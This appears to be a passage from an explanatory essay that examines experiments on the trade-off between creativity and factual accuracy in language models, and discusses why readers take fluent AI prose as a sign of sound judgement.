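Their first experiment switched off parts of the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, small components compute an update and add it to a running list of numbers for each token. Some of these components, called attention heads, bring in information from other tokens, while others, called MLP blocks, transform each token's own list. The experiment had four steps:

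1. The researchers replaced one component's output with its average output, so that it no longer responded to the particular text. They did this for every attention head and every quarter of an MLP block, one at a time.
2. Each time, they measured how much the model's creativity scores fell on two story-writing benchmarks. One scores how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next, a measure called surprise. On the other, GPT-4 judges stories that have to satisfy up to 39 requirements.
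3. They combined the two rankings and kept the ten components whose removal hurt creativity most.
4. They switched off each of the ten while the model answered factual questions, and compared the results with those from 200 components chosen at random.

Several of the ten components improved accuracy on both sets of questions far more than the random ones did. With one attention head switched off, for example, Llama, which had answered Greedo, correctly named Jabba the Hutt as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. But the published comparisons include only the components that clearly beat the random ones, so they overstate the effect of the ten as a group.

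The second experiment used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes. To find a creativity direction, Glazer and colleagues had each model write 50 stories with instructions to avoid the obvious plot and 50 with instructions to write something straightforward. They averaged the internal activity over each story and subtracted the second set's average from the first's to get a direction *v*. While the model answered trivia questions or wrote new stories, they replaced its activity *h* at one layer with

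*h* + α*v*

A positive α steers the model towards creativity, and a negative α steers it away. The table shows the unsteered model and the two extreme values of α tested.

| α | Llama, trivia accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, trivia accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 (no steering) | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +2 (towards creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

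Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points and lowered surprise by about a quarter. Steering toward creativity lowered accuracy a lot and raised surprise only a little. Qwen lost a quarter of its correct answers, while surprise rose by 5%. At α = 1.5 it had already lost almost 7 points of accuracy, and its stories were slightly less surprising than without steering. Glazer and colleagues rescaled both measures in their graph to run from lowest to highest, which hides how little surprise increased.

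They also built a direction for factual accuracy from the difference between correct and incorrect trivia answers. In both models, the creativity direction pointed much the same way as the direction towards wrong answers, with a cosine of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). As a control, they compared the creativity direction with one for positive versus negative film reviews. The cosine was close to zero in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. Two directions can therefore be moderately related for reasons other than the trade-off, though the relationship was weaker in the control than with wrong answers.

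Finally, they steered the models with both directions while they took two tests of divergent thinking.

| Test and model | No steering | Towards creativity | Away from creativity | Away from factual accuracy | Towards factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT, Llama | 19.29 | 28.57 | 16.24 | 22.38 | 18.33 |
| AUT, Qwen | 10.08 | 10.51 | 9.81 | 10.97 | 9.95 |
| DAT, Llama | 74.65 | 74.36 | 70.60 | 74.53 | 74.15 |
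| DAT, Qwen | 68.10 | 73.67 | 65.45 | 70.61 | 60.68 |

Steering away from factual accuracy raised three of the four scores, even though the researchers had derived that direction entirely from trivia questions. Llama's DAT score hardly changed, except that it fell 4 points when they steered the model away from creativity. The link therefore extends beyond stories, but randomly chosen nouns also score well on the DAT, so a higher score may mean only that the model's choices had become more erratic.

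Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural property of how these models represent and generate text. Their interventions show that, in two small models, some of the same internal activity affects both novelty and factual recall. This could reflect a shared mechanism for invention, but a simpler explanation is that the steered direction controls how readily the model chooses unlikely words. Choosing them more often would make stories less predictable and trivia answers worse, much as a high temperature can. Comparing steering with a temperature increase that produced equally surprising stories would help separate the two explanations.

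The study is weaker evidence about critical thinking, because remembering who played a television character isn't the same as judging a claim. A model that leaned more towards common answers could recall more facts and still reason worse. On the bat-and-ball problem, for example, the common answer of 10 cents is wrong. The study also didn't vary training, so it can't show that training for accuracy reduces novelty. In Schapiro and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models this study used, kept most of its variety through instruction tuning, and its DAT score went up.

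Both abilities can improve from one generation of models to the next, even if each model trades one against the other. A car uses more fuel at 130 kilometres an hour than at 90, yet a new car may be both faster and more economical than an old one. Developers may also be able to avoid the trade-off. Glazer and colleagues suggest designs that switch between a creative and a factual mode, and they cite research in which some methods of reducing hallucinations lowered creativity while others raised it.

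### Do the tests have to be valid first?

All three answers so far depend on tests designed for people. If the scores don't measure the two abilities in a model, a correlation between them is not evidence about how the abilities are related. On this view, it is premature to ask whether creativity implies critical thinking in a model. For example, the greedy program's DAT score is higher than any human average, but nobody would take that as evidence about its judgement.

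In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each ability by several methods to check whether tests measure the abilities they are meant to. Two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than two tests of different abilities. Even the human evidence partly fails this check. In Park and colleagues' study, the exercise in spotting flawed claims correlated at 0.15 with the California items, which are supposed to measure the same ability, and at 0.29 with the number of hypotheses a student could think of, a measure of creativity. There were only five California items, so noise may explain the 0.15 correlation, but by a strict standard it is premature even in people to ask whether one ability implies the other.

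The objection is much weaker when the question is about tasks instead of hidden abilities. Huang and colleagues distinguish claims about performance, such as how original a model's answers are, from claims about the psychological process behind them, and point out that the first can be true without the second. To find out whether models that write better stories also catch more errors in a manuscript, a publisher needs only good measures of story quality and errors caught.

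Such answers will not generalise far. Catching factual errors in a novel may not predict catching weak arguments in a grant application, and a result for this year's models may not hold for next year's. Validity matters again when someone extrapolates from the tasks in a study to untested tasks, as people usually do when they say that a system "is" creative or a critical thinker.

### Why fluent prose passes for judgement

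Most users never see these scores. When a model's reply is clear and well organised, they assume that whoever wrote it has thought the matter through. This assumption is reasonable with human writers, because writing clearly about a subject takes effort and usually some understanding of it, and the education that teaches people to write also gives them practice in weighing arguments.

Fluent prose can lose its value as a clue to good judgment when the writer is a model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of people's well-judged reports are fluent, compared with 20% of their badly judged ones. A reader who starts out undecided, at 50%, should then think a fluent report 80% likely to be well judged. If a model writes fluent prose in 95% of its well-judged reports and 93% of its badly judged ones, an equally fluent report from the model should move the reader only from 50% to about 50.5%.

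This happened with real replies in Akimitsu's microeconomics exam. When the prompt asked for explanations, adding an irrelevant passage cut the share of replies with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%, but the share containing an explanation barely changed (93% and 92%). Asking again would not have done much to reveal the drop in correct reasoning, because the models' answers were about equally stable over five attempts with and without the passage.

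Readers respond to form even in a single sentence. In 2000 the psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh showed people unfamiliar sayings, some of which rhymed, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals". Others saw versions that meant the same but didn't rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The effect shrank when the researchers told people to separate the content from the poetic wording.

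Experiments with language models have found a similar pattern. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read models' answers with explanations and judged how likely the answers were to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

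In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Such phrases help only if they appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong, because readers can't tell which answers to doubt if every answer is hedged.

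These experiments measure trust in a particular answer. They didn't test the further inference that a model which writes well would also have noticed a mistake in the request. A newsletter editor makes that inference when she gives a model her traffic figures, gets back an elegant paragraph and concludes that the figures must be right. Models report far more flaws when told to look for them, so she would learn more by asking the model to check the figures than by rereading the paragraph.
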